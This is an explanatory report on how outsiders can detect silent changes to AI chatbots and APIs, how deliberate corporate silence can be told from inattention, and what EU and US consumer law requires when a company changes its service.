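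The team tested the method by slightly altering copies of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a test scores an altered model higher than an unaltered one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The log-probability test averaged 0.915 and could detect a single step of fine-tuning, in which a model learns from one example. Checking an endpoint hourly for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices.

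### What the field study found

The team then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's responses with the previous day's and, instead of using p-values, flagged a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. The change in the example above would have been too small to be flagged.

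The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but the rate of change also differed between providers. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had three changes in 11.3 endpoint-years (monitoring time summed over their endpoints), or about 0.3 a year per endpoint. The other seven providers, which serve open-weight models, had 34 changes in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about 1.1 a year per endpoint. Publishing a model's weights evidently doesn't ensure that the companies hosting it will serve it unchanged.

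None of the suspected changes was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This is good evidence that large changes there were uncommon, but it doesn't show that OpenAI changed nothing. The team watched those endpoints for a combined 6.9 years. If each endpoint had changed 0.4 times a year, independently of the others, there would be about a 6 percent chance of seeing no changes. The strict rule would also have missed smaller changes.

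The team asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody outside these companies knows how many of the 37 were real changes to a model.

### Tests that need only text

Only 23 percent of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that doesn't need them. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens have almost equal probability.

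Developers can often set a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens. At a temperature of zero, it should always choose the most likely one. If two tokens are almost tied, tiny variations in the calculation can change which one the model chooses, so the same prompt sometimes gets "Hello" and sometimes "Hi". A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and it stops giving one of the two answers.

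To find border inputs, the researchers send many very short prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one distinct answer. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and later collect three new answers to each for comparison. One prompt would not be enough, because if two answers are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time.

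The researchers found at least one border input on 73 to 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes, counting only those that lasted at least four days. One matched the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, newer one on January 29, 2026. This match shows that the test detected a change the provider had confirmed.

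An older method compares longer samples of text. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from an endpoint, and the same number from a reference. The reference can be a model's published weights or the same endpoint at an earlier date. Their test measures how often two texts have the same character or token in the same position. If texts from different sources match less often than texts from the same source, the sources probably differ.

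In simulations, the test detected typical alterations, such as storing the weights at lower precision, 77.4 percent of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Because the test used Meta's weights as the reference, it could reveal an endpoint that had differed from the start, which monitoring over time would miss, but it could not show when a difference arose.

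The newest of these tests asks a model to make arbitrary choices, such as picking a number, a letter or a color. Each model tends to pick some answers more than others, and these differ from model to model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the answers with a stored record. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5 percent of the time. They designed it to catch resellers who substitute a cheaper model, so the differences it had to detect were large.

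| Method | What the tester needs | Cost of hourly checks for a year | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | An endpoint that returns them | $0.14 | AUC of 0.915 for small alterations |
| Border inputs | The first word of each answer, and prompts that produce a tie | $2.20 | AUC of 0.90 for small alterations |
| Text samples | Text answers and a reference | $146 | AUC of 0.67 for small alterations |
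| Arbitrary choices | Text answers and a reference | About $26 to $420 | Over 99.5 percent correct for a replaced model; small alterations not measured |

The first three costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices. The last is the cost of hourly audits for a year, at the $0.003 to $0.048 per audit that Miao and colleagues estimate. The AUC figures come from two studies that altered somewhat different sets of models, so the gap between 0.915 and 0.90 means little. The text-sample test can also be cheaper and more accurate than the table shows. At a temperature of zero, Chauvin and colleagues got an AUC of 0.88 from it for $67 a year.

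### Evidence from outside the model

A change in a product's instructions or settings can leave traces that are easier to interpret than a shift in probabilities. For example, comparing saved copies of a published system prompt shows which lines changed, but not whether the product uses the published text. Abraham and Bucknall left the content of system prompts out of their scorecard because outsiders cannot inspect the prompts running in production.

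Outsiders can also compare earlier and later versions of a company's documentation. Abraham and Bucknall reconstructed earlier versions of providers' pages from the Internet Archive, which stores dated copies of websites. A copy of OpenAI's model release notes from late January 2026 could show whether the page mentioned the cut in ChatGPT's thinking time before February 4.

Outsiders can also examine installed software. Claude Code sends its effort level and system prompt from the user's computer, so a technically skilled user could, in principle, compare two versions of the program or record what each one sends. Recordings made before and after the changes could have revealed the lower effort level in March 2026 and the 25-word limit in April. They would reveal less about ChatGPT in a browser, where OpenAI controls the thinking time from its own servers. An installed program may also contain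 code that the company hasn't switched on.

Users' session logs cover the product as people use it, which the endpoint tests don't. But they are hard to compare over time, because the work varies from day to day and the program may change what it records, as happened with the hidden thinking in Stella Laurenzo's analysis of Claude Code. Repeating a fixed set of tasks in fresh sessions, and noting the date, plan, model and effort level each time, would remove much of that uncertainty. ChatGPT subscribers could also have timed the answers to a fixed set of questions in January. Consistently shorter waits would have suggested that the model was thinking less, though faster servers could also have shortened them.

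### What a detected change leaves open

A detected change may have nothing to do with the model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends an endpoint 800 short requests at a time and compares the answers with earlier ones. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The monitor had correctly detected that the answers changed, but this did not prove that the model was new.

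Miao and colleagues found that, for some models, even minor configuration changes made their test report a difference when the model was the same. This sensitivity is useful for someone looking for changed defaults, but the test can't distinguish a new system prompt from a new model.

A test can also miss a real change. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that passing the text-sample test does not prove that a reseller is serving the right model, because the test covers only the answers it collected. The log-probability method checks only the first token, so it could miss a change that makes answers shorter but leaves their opening unchanged.

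Gradual rollouts are even harder to detect. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) mixed texts from two OpenAI models and compared how predictable the writing was. Their test detected a rise in the second model's share from 1 to 5 percent, but missed a rise from zero to 1 percent even with 22,000 texts in each sample. Larger problems can also escape notice. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that went undetected for weeks in 2025, although at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

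Providers can make testing harder, intentionally or not. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token tests there, though OpenAI's own interface still allowed them. Contracts are a broader obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers they examined either restrict benchmarking or forbid competitive uses in terms broad enough to discourage it.

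No test can show who decided on a change. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt three times. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the public explanations were rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. A monitor could have detected the change in Grok's answers each time, but only people with access to xAI's internal records could establish who had changed the prompt.

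## How can deliberate silence be told from inattention?

People who ask whether a company made a silent change on purpose are usually asking whether it chose the change, whether it foresaw the effect on users, and whether it chose not to tell them. The answers can differ, and each needs its own evidence. Companies often reveal in a release note or postmortem whether they chose a change, and their test results are evidence of what they foresaw. Evidence that someone chose not to tell users rarely becomes public, although that choice is what most people mean when they accuse a company of being sneaky.

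### Three questions about intent

OpenAI's late note on the January cuts to ChatGPT's thinking time covered two deliberate cuts and one that the company called unintentional. OpenAI could have documented the deliberate cuts when it made them, but it couldn't have documented the accidental one until it found the error, so the same gap in the notes may have had two causes.

A deliberate change can have effects that surprise the company. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini because content flags had risen. The company had meant the update to improve the length of the model's answers, and presumably didn't expect the rise.

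A company can also deliberately stay silent about an accidental change. Suppose an engineer finds that a bug has halved a model's reasoning effort for a week, fixes it, and agrees with a manager not to mention it. The company chose the silence even though it had not chosen the change or foreseen its effect. By contrast, Anthropic chose to lower Claude Code's default in March 2026, knew from its tests that quality would slip a little, and announced the change.

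A team may leave out a changelog entry because nobody thought to write one. The omission becomes deliberate once a user has pointed it out and someone with the power to add the entry has read the complaint but still doesn't add it.

### Changes that nobody in charge wanted

Some changes are side effects of the metric a company uses in training. In 2026, OpenAI explained why its newer models kept using goblins and gremlins as metaphors. According to The Automated Daily's *OpenAI’s “goblin” metaphor bug & Meta smart-glasses privacy controversy* (2026), an episode of an AI-generated podcast, the company linked the habit to a "Nerdy" personality setting. The reward model, which scores answers during training, had been giving that style extra points. Although someone chose what to reward, presumably nobody intended the goblin metaphors. OpenAI also had nothing to gain from them, so this is an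 unusually clear case of an unintended change.

The same process can produce a change that suits the company. Suppose a provider tests several levels of reasoning and adopts the one that brings the most users back the next day. If people with quick questions outnumber people with hard problems, the test may favor a low level, which is also cheaper to run. Answers to hard problems would then get worse without anyone intending it, because the provider chose a metric that couldn't detect the decline. OpenAI's launch of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 was a mixed case, because its testers had given the people in charge reason to doubt their metric.

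An employee can also change a product without permission, as xAI says happened with its chatbot Grok. The employee then acts deliberately, but without the managers' knowledge. Whether the company intended the change depends on whose intentions count as the company's.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organization can have its own intentions if its procedures let it form judgments and act on them consistently. Those judgments can differ from its members' views. Suppose three managers have agreed to announce any change that users will notice and that will make some answers worse.

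| Manager | Will users notice? | Will some answers get worse? | So should the company announce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote only on the announcement, the company stays silent, even though most of them think users will notice and most think some answers will worsen. None of them broke the rule or wanted to hide anything. On List and Pettit's view, it makes more sense to look for the company's intention in its procedures, such as what it asks managers to vote on and what it does when the result conflicts with its own rule.

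In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that willful blindness requires a person to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company that cancels a quality test because it expects a bad result would fit this description, but one that never thought of running the test would not, even if it was careless.

### Which evidence separates the explanations?

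Evidence helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. Internal documents and testimony are the best evidence of this kind. Hardly anyone asks a colleague in writing to leave a change out of the notes unless they want to keep it quiet. Messages from the time are better than later recollections, since former employees may misremember or hold a grudge. The New York Times interviews about GPT-4o are the fullest testimony in the cases described so far, but they concern what OpenAI's staff knew about the model, not how anyone wrote the release note.

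A notice built into a product shows that the company thought about disclosure, because somebody had to write it and decide who would see it and when. The dialog that Anthropic added to Claude Code in March 2026 is hard to reconcile with a plan to hide the lower default. A product that identifies its model only when a user asks also shows that somebody considered disclosure and decided to limit it.

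Entries for smaller changes weaken some excuses for leaving out larger ones. On October 21, 2026, OpenAI recorded in its ChatGPT notes that subscribers in Vietnam could now pay with MoMo. A company that records this can't easily argue that a cut in thinking time was too minor to mention. But customers need to know about a new payment method to use it, so OpenAI had another reason to announce this change.

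It is fairer to compare an omission with changes of the same kind in the same notes at about the same time. In April 2026, Anthropic recorded other changes to Claude Code's instructions but not the line that limited messages to 25 words. Anthropic therefore did not generally leave out changes to instructions, though somebody may have forgotten this one.

Asking who gains from a change is less useful, because companies also announce changes that benefit them. In August 2025, Anthropic revised its privacy policy so that it could train on Claude users' conversations unless they turned a setting off. Previously, they had to turn it on. Wheeler (2025) reported in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that the new terms were public nearly four weeks before they took effect. It can also be hard to say who gains, since a change such as shorter thinking saves the provider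 money and the user time.

The speed of a correction mostly shows how seriously a company took the complaints. A company that made an honest mistake wants to fix it quickly, and so does one that users have caught hiding something. A delay is more revealing if outsiders know when the company learned of the problem, but they seldom do.

The consistency of later statements is the weakest evidence. The people who write them may have had nothing to do with the change, and honest accounts contain errors. Anthropic's postmortem on Claude Code, for example, gave an end date that was two days too early for some subscribers.

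A change in what a company will deny deserves more attention than a wrong date, but it can also be hard to interpret. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) describes a dispute between OpenAI and Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden. After one of OpenAI's models produced a proof in his field, Thom asked the company whether his ChatGPT sessions had entered its training data and whether the system could access them while it worked. By his account, an OpenAI researcher replied only that this did not happen.

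OpenAI was more cautious about a later proof, which overlapped with the work of two other researchers. It said that nobody had accessed specific user data, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Thom considers the answer he received too broad and, in hindsight, dishonest. But the two statements concern different proofs, so they don't directly contradict each other, and Thom has not claimed to have conclusive evidence.

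### How much does a missing entry prove?

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It multiplies the odds before the evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other:

$$\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(I\mid E)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(I)}\times\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(E\mid I)}$$

Here *D* means the company wanted to keep the change quiet, *I* means nobody was paying attention to the notes, and *E* is the evidence. The numbers in the following example are invented.

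Suppose that, before reading the notes, someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance of deliberate silence and an 80 percent chance of inattention, so the odds are 1 to 4. A company that wants silence would omit the entry 95 percent of the time, because an employee occasionally records the change anyway. An inattentive company would omit it 80 percent of the time, because employees write some entries out of habit. The table adds three pieces of evidence in turn.

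| Evidence | Probability if deliberate | Probability if inattentive | Likelihood ratio | Probability of deliberate silence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change has no entry | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 23% |
| The same notes record something trivial | 60% | 30% | 2 | 37% |
| A leaked message asks a colleague to leave the change out | 30% | 1% | 30 | 95% |

The missing entry raises the probability of deliberate silence only from 20 to 23 percent, because it is likely under both explanations. Someone who started at 50 percent would end at 54. The leaked message makes by far the biggest difference, even though most companies that wanted silence would never produce one.

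The calculation treats the pieces of evidence as independent, which is a poor assumption for repeated omissions. Ten missing entries would multiply the odds by about 5.6 if they were independent, raising the probability from 20 to 58 percent. But if nobody on a team is responsible for the notes, the team will miss all ten for the same reason, and the last nine add very little evidence.

A missing changelog entry is much better evidence that the company has no reliable process for recording changes than that it deliberately stayed silent. Users can complain about poor record-keeping without knowing anyone's motives.

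### A test that uses many changes

Inattention should affect good and bad news about equally, whereas a company that conceals things will mostly conceal bad news. This suggests a test:

1. Collect changes that somebody has confirmed without relying on the release notes, for example by measurement, from saved copies of documentation or through a later admission.
2. Ask people who don't know which changes the company recorded to decide whether each one favors users or the company.
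3. Check whether the company had recorded each change by the day it took effect.
4. Compare the two rates.

A sample of changes taken from release notes excludes any change the notes omit. Endpoint monitors can detect those changes, but they don't show who benefits. Company admissions explain why a change was made, but companies may admit mainly to changes that caused a scandal.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that researchers have confirmed 70 changes at one company.

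| Who benefits | Recorded | Not recorded | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 34 | 6 | 85% |
| The company | 15 | 15 | 50% |

If the company recorded both kinds of change equally often, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. In a smaller sample, with 9 of 10 changes recorded in the first row and 4 of 8 in the second, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 12 percent of the time, so a handful of well-known incidents is not enough evidence.

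Even the larger sample wouldn't prove that anyone had decided to hide a change. Suppose marketing staff write the notes. They hear about every new feature, because they have to promote it, but engineers tell them about only 40 percent of adjustments to existing settings, regardless of who benefits. The same totals can then arise without any concealment:

| Who benefits | New features recorded | Adjustments recorded | All changes recorded |
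|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 30 of 30 | 4 of 10 | 34 of 40 |
| The company | 5 of 5 | 10 of 25 | 15 of 30 |

The company records every feature and 40 percent of adjustments in both rows. The overall gap arises only because most changes that favor users are features and most that favor the company are adjustments. Researchers could discover this by comparing adjustments only with adjustments.

If a gap remained, the marketing staff could still be the cause, because people whose job is promotion may leave out bad news by habit, without anyone deciding to hide a particular change. But managers who read such notes year after year can see what is missing, and if they keep having marketing staff write them, the bias is at least partly their choice.

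There are too few confirmed cases to run the test on OpenAI or Anthropic, and the known ones are mixed. Anthropic published its new training terms in advance, even though they favored the company. It also left its April 2026 fix for the bug that made Claude Code forgetful out of the changelog, although the fix was good news for users. A company that hid only bad news would have had no reason to omit the fix, unless it worried that the entry would draw attention to the bug.

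### The altered Grok prompts

xAI's explanations for Grok's altered system prompts, which Chauvin and colleagues summarize as "rogue employees or bad updates", are a test of how much a company's own account can establish. In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or Elon Musk, xAI's owner, of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of the company's founders, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone.

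In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorized modification that bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks on who could edit them, and monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock. In July, after Grok posted antisemitic messages, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the chatbot and said the update had been live for 16 hours.

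xAI says an individual chose the changes in February and May without the company's knowledge, so it could not have announced them. Alternatively, a manager may have approved or tolerated the changes, and the company disowned them when users noticed. The quick removal of the instructions is consistent with both explanations. The February instruction protected Musk's reputation, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because an employee hoping to please Musk would have had the same reason to add it as somebody acting on orders.

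The text of the instruction doesn't show which of the two explanations is right either, because it shows what its author wanted but not who authorized it. xAI's own records of edits and approvals would show which is right.

The May incident is harder to excuse than the February one, even if xAI's account is accurate. By May, the company had known for about three months that one employee could change what Grok told people on X. It may not have wanted the second change, but it was responsible for the controls that failed to stop it.

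Publishing the prompts was a sensible remedy, but it helps only if the fault is in the prompt. xAI attributed the July fault to code outside the prompt.

### ChatGPT's safety routing

In September 2025, ChatGPT began switching models during emotionally sensitive conversations. Only the individual switches were hidden, as Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the system in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Some press coverage called the switching secret, including *OpenAI faces backlash over secret ChatGPT model switching* (2025), which described paying customers complaining that the company was overriding their choice of model.

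OpenAI clearly chose the change and knew it would alter the answers, because that was its purpose. Turley said the other models would handle such conversations "with extra care". It is less certain whether the company foresaw the anger, but many users had objected when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August. Turley then called the failure to keep offering GPT-4o "a miss" and said people needed "some level of predictability" when there was a major change, as Heath reported in *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*. Someone who had gone back to GPT-4o afterward might now get a different model mid-conversation.

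Turley was responding to the removal of a model, and OpenAI gave notice before it finally retired GPT-4o in 2026. The routing therefore did not clearly go against what he had said, though it is hard to reconcile with the broader idea of predictability.

The best evidence that OpenAI chose not to label the switches is that ChatGPT identified the active model only when a user asked. OpenAI kept this arrangement after the complaints, writing in its October 3 model release notes that ChatGPT would "continue" to identify the model on request.

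Turley's statement doesn't give OpenAI's reason for leaving the switch between models unlabelled, and the design is consistent with at least three. From a label appearing halfway through a painful conversation, users could learn that software had judged them to be in distress, which might do harm. They would also be able to work out how to reword a message to avoid the switch. Or OpenAI may have expected fewer complaints if fewer people noticed. It could have addressed the worry about distress by showing a small model name beside every answer, whether or not it had switched models.

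The release notes are weaker evidence of deliberate silence. The model notes have three entries for September 2025, including one on a coding model becoming available to developers, but none on the routing test. The test first appears there on October 3, in an entry about an update to GPT-5 Instant. A test that the company might have withdrawn is easier to overlook than a finished feature, and the general announcement had already appeared elsewhere.

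The financial motive of hiding savings doesn't explain the pattern well either. In September, OpenAI was sending some of these conversations to reasoning models, which usually cost more to run. In the October entry, it announced that it would send them to GPT-5 Instant instead, because it now did just as well and answered faster. So the model notes left out a change that probably raised OpenAI's costs and recorded one that probably lowered them.

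### The opt-out that users found switched back on

In September 2026, users reported that a ChatGPT privacy setting had changed by itself. The setting, "Improve the model for everyone", lets OpenAI train on a person's conversations. The person who started a Hacker News thread about it had turned it off, made "a careful note" of when, and later found it on again. According to The AI Downside's account of the replies, one user had turned the setting off the week before and found it on that morning, and another found it on after resubscribing and updating the app. Others, notably in the European Union, said theirs had stayed off for months or years.

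In this case, it isn't certain that there was a change. OpenAI could have reset the choice on purpose, or a bug could have reset it during an update or a change of plan. The app could have displayed the wrong setting while OpenAI's servers kept the right one. Some users could have misremembered their choice or looked at a different account.

According to OpenAI's *Does the "Improve the model for everyone" setting sync*, the setting belongs to the account rather than the device, so a new phone or a reinstalled app shouldn't change it. If the setting works as described, a reset after an app update would be a malfunction or a display error. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* suggests some sources of confusion. Someone with both a personal and a business plan could see different settings because the defaults differ, and voice conversations have a separate control.

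The number of reports is hard to interpret because a dispute about training on mathematicians' conversations was in the news that week, which gave many people a reason to check. Suppose 100,000 people looked at their setting and one in a thousand wrongly remembered turning it off. That would produce 100 sincere reports even if no setting had been reset. Faulty memory wouldn't easily explain a report from somebody who had kept a dated note, so that report deserves more weight than the rest.

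The difference between regions suggests that the company reset the choice on purpose, but doesn't prove it. A company doing this deliberately would have good reason to leave out users in the European Union, where privacy law is stricter. But a bug could produce the same difference if accounts there use different consent software. It also isn't clear that the difference was real, since nobody counted how many European users had checked and found the setting on.

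OpenAI stood to gain training data from a reset, but secretly changing a switch that users can see would be an odd way to get it. As Notebookcheck points out, users can't audit what happens behind the switch. A company willing to ignore opt-outs could therefore leave it off and train on the conversations anyway. A deliberate reset would make more sense if the company wanted to say later that the setting had been on. Nothing in the reports shows that OpenAI ignored opt-outs or deliberately reset the setting.

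Two OpenAI employees responded, but neither explained the reports. Thomas Sottiaux was answering a different complaint, from a developer who argued that having two ways to opt out made people doubt that one was enough. Sottiaux called this "flatly false" and said that OpenAI respected the choice wherever a user made it. The other employee wrote in the Hacker News thread that the company took "a great deal of painstaking care to respect people's privacy". The AI Downside published its account on September 11, within two days of the first reports, when OpenAI might still have been investigating, so the lack of an explanation by then is weak evidence of either deliberate silence or inattention.

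Technical traces can mislead people who try to settle the question themselves. In *Bug fix*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user found a value named "isOptedOut" in a ChatGPT cookie, a small file that a website stores in the browser. Another user read the code that refers to the value and concluded that it appears to control whether the cookie keeps details such as the person's name and email address. The value was not evidence about consent to training, despite its name.

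Signs that OpenAI had trained on a conversation wouldn't prove a reset either. According to The AI Downside, if a user who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI can still use the whole conversation.

A controlled trial would be more informative than further anecdotes. Researchers could turn the setting off in 50 new accounts, record the screen, then update the app, cancel and resubscribe, and check the setting again. They would need a second group of accounts in the European Union to test the regional difference. If none of the 50 switched back, the rate of resets under those conditions would probably be below 6 percent. A rare bug could still affect many people, and the trial could miss one that OpenAI had already fixed. If it still has the records, OpenAI could settle the matter by checking when the setting changed on the complainants' accounts and whether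 the user or the company's software changed it.

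## When does the law require notice of a changed default?

European consumer law comes closest to requiring companies to announce a changed default. A company that makes a paid chatbot noticeably worse generally has to tell its EU subscribers beforehand and let them cancel. US federal law has no general requirement to give such notice, but misleading customers can be illegal even when it's accidental. AI laws in the EU and US mostly concern the dangers of powerful models, so lowering a default reasoning setting would rarely trigger them.

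### Modifying a service under EU law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) covers contracts in which businesses ("traders") supply digital content and services to consumers. Each member state implements it through its own laws, but the rules on modifying a service are fully harmonized, so they should be the same in every member state. They don't protect companies that buy subscriptions for their staff, although, judging by OpenAI's release notes, those customers already seem to get better notice than consumers do.

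Article 19 applies when a trader supplies a service over time and changes it more than is necessary to keep it in line with the contract. It would therefore not cover a security patch that keeps the service working as promised. For changes it does cover, the contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, the change must come at no extra cost to the consumer, and the trader must inform the consumer clearly.

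If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the trader must also describe the change and its timing "reasonably in advance" on a durable medium. A durable medium is something the consumer can keep and reread, such as an email. Consumers can cancel free of charge within 30 days of receiving the notice or of the change, whichever is later. They lose this right if the trader lets them keep the unmodified service at no extra cost, but the trader must still tell them about that option in advance.

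Suppose OpenAI's January 2026 cut to ChatGPT's thinking time had more than a minor effect on an EU subscriber. The February 4 release note came 25 days too late to be advance notice, and a web page that OpenAI can edit is unlikely to count as a durable medium. If the note did count as notice, the subscriber could have canceled until March 6. OpenAI had also lowered the Extended setting, which would weaken any argument that subscribers could keep the old service by switching to it from Standard.

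Anthropic would have had a stronger defense in March, because Claude Code users could restore high effort with one command, which could have removed their right to cancel. But Anthropic's dialog apparently appeared when the change took effect, so if the effect was more than minor, the dialog would not have met the requirement for advance notice.

Much therefore depends on the word "minor", which Article 19 doesn't define. Anthropic described the loss in its own tests as slight, while one user said quality had nosedived. Both could be right, since a cut that badly disrupts a programmer's work may not affect someone who asks for recipes.

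The trader's motive matters only because the contract must give a valid reason for the change. Article 19 doesn't suit accidental changes well, because a trader can't give advance notice of a bug. A subscriber harmed by a bug would rely instead on the directive's rules about services that fall short of the contract, which don't require proof of intent either.

The European Union's newer *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) adds several practices to a list of those banned as unfair in all circumstances. Under point 23d, a trader may not withhold from consumers the fact that a software update will negatively affect their use of a digital service. The point has no exception for minor effects. Member states had to apply the new rules from September 27, 2026, too late to cover the cuts in ChatGPT and Claude Code.

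It's unclear whether lowering a default value on a company's own servers is a "software update". The directive's definition includes functionality updates, and its example is a new operating system that slows down a phone. A retrained model seems to fit that description better than a changed setting, though a court could reasonably decide that subscribers need the same protection from both.

Point 23d doesn't mention intent, but a trader can only withhold information it has. The directive's preamble addresses this by saying that traders who develop updates are generally expected to know about such effects. A company would have little defense for not disclosing a decline that its tests had shown, and it could not safely rely on its ignorance if it had run no tests.

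### Why US deception law doesn't require intent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that covers most companies selling to consumers. Under its 1983 test, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and concerns something that matters to their decisions. The ban sets no fixed notice period, but in practice a company has to disclose a change when silence would leave its customers with a false impression.

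This test concerns what customers are likely to believe, so the FTC doesn't have to prove what the company intended. For example, two companies might advertise an average of 40 seconds of thinking per question and then cut it to 20. One forgets to update its advertisement, while the other leaves it up to avoid complaints. Both companies' customers get 20 seconds less than they paid for. If the law required proof of intent, the first company's customers would have no remedy, and the second company could claim that it forgot too.

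Evidence that a company chose to stay silent rarely becomes public, so claims would seldom succeed if the law required proof of that choice. What the company knew can still matter later, for example when a court considers civil penalties.

The FTC can also act against unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Users can hardly avoid a change they don't know about. But a company that shortened its model's thinking could point to faster answers as a benefit, and the harm would be hard to measure. A deception case is usually simpler if the company has made a clear claim.

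AI companies seldom make such claims about their defaults. An exception is xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (July 2026), in which the company wrote, "We never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models." If xAI quietly lowered the model's default effort, a customer could use that sentence against it. xAI might reply that the model was just as intelligent and was only thinking for less time, much as Anthropic said that it never intentionally degrades its models. But the FTC's test is how a reasonable customer would read the claim, and that customer may not draw this distinction. An announced reduction would be consistent with the promise.

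In May 2025, OpenAI made a hedged promise to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models. That promise would be harder to use, because OpenAI may not regard thinking time as part of the model.

Deception law is somewhat stricter than Semantic Versioning because it covers omissions. A company that sells a plan mainly on the depth of its model's reasoning could mislead subscribers by reducing that depth without telling them, even if it never published a figure for it.

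The FTC's clearest warning about quiet changes concerns data. It appeared in a February 13, 2024 blog post about AI companies and others that quietly change their terms of service. According to a summary in the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2024), a company may break the law if it adopts looser data practices and tells consumers only by retroactively amending its terms or privacy policy. The law firm Loeb & Loeb, in *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024), reads the post as ruling out updates without prominent notice or consent.

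In passages quoted by VentureBeat, the FTC suggested that companies might make such changes "surreptitiously" to avoid a backlash. But it addressed its warning to "any firm that reneges on its user privacy commitments", whether or not the firm had tried to hide the change. The post is guidance on how the FTC reads the law, so it would still have to prove a violation in each case.

### Why changes to data use get better notice

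A privacy policy contains written commitments about information people have already handed over. If a company starts training on old conversations after promising not to, users can point to that promise. Subscribers usually have no comparable text to cite when a company reduces its chatbot's reasoning time.

Anthropic's August 2025 change to training on consumers' conversations by default shows how much notice a company can give. Anthropic announced the new terms on its website and showed existing Free, Pro and Max users a notice inside Claude, with the training setting already on. Users could postpone their choice until a deadline, after which they had to choose to continue using Claude. The terms covered only new conversations and old ones that users resumed, which avoided most of the retroactive change that the FTC had warned about.

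The notice reached people before the new terms applied to them and required them to respond. The default still favored Anthropic, because anyone who clicked "Accept" without looking at the switch agreed to training. Many people probably did this, as the research on defaults would predict. Notice also helps only if the setting stays where the user put it, and the disputed reports about ChatGPT's opt-out raised doubts about that.

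Anthropic and OpenAI have the technical means to handle a lower reasoning default the same way, by showing subscribers the old and new levels and asking them to pick one. Claude Code's dialog in March 2026 came fairly close, but users didn't have to choose.

Users still learn little about what companies do with the data afterwards. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which scores the company on disclosure, gave Anthropic zero on an item about the usage data it trains on. Someone who left the switch on would know that Anthropic might use their conversations, but not much about how it used them in training.

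California's AB 2013 also requires developers to post documentation about their training data before they make a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. In its disclosure, at the end of its safety framework, xAI (2025) lists "data from users" among the sources for every Grok model except Grok 1, but doesn't say which users or how they could have objected. Readers can learn from this that xAI trains on user data, but it's no substitute for telling people when the default for their own account changes.

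### California's law on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

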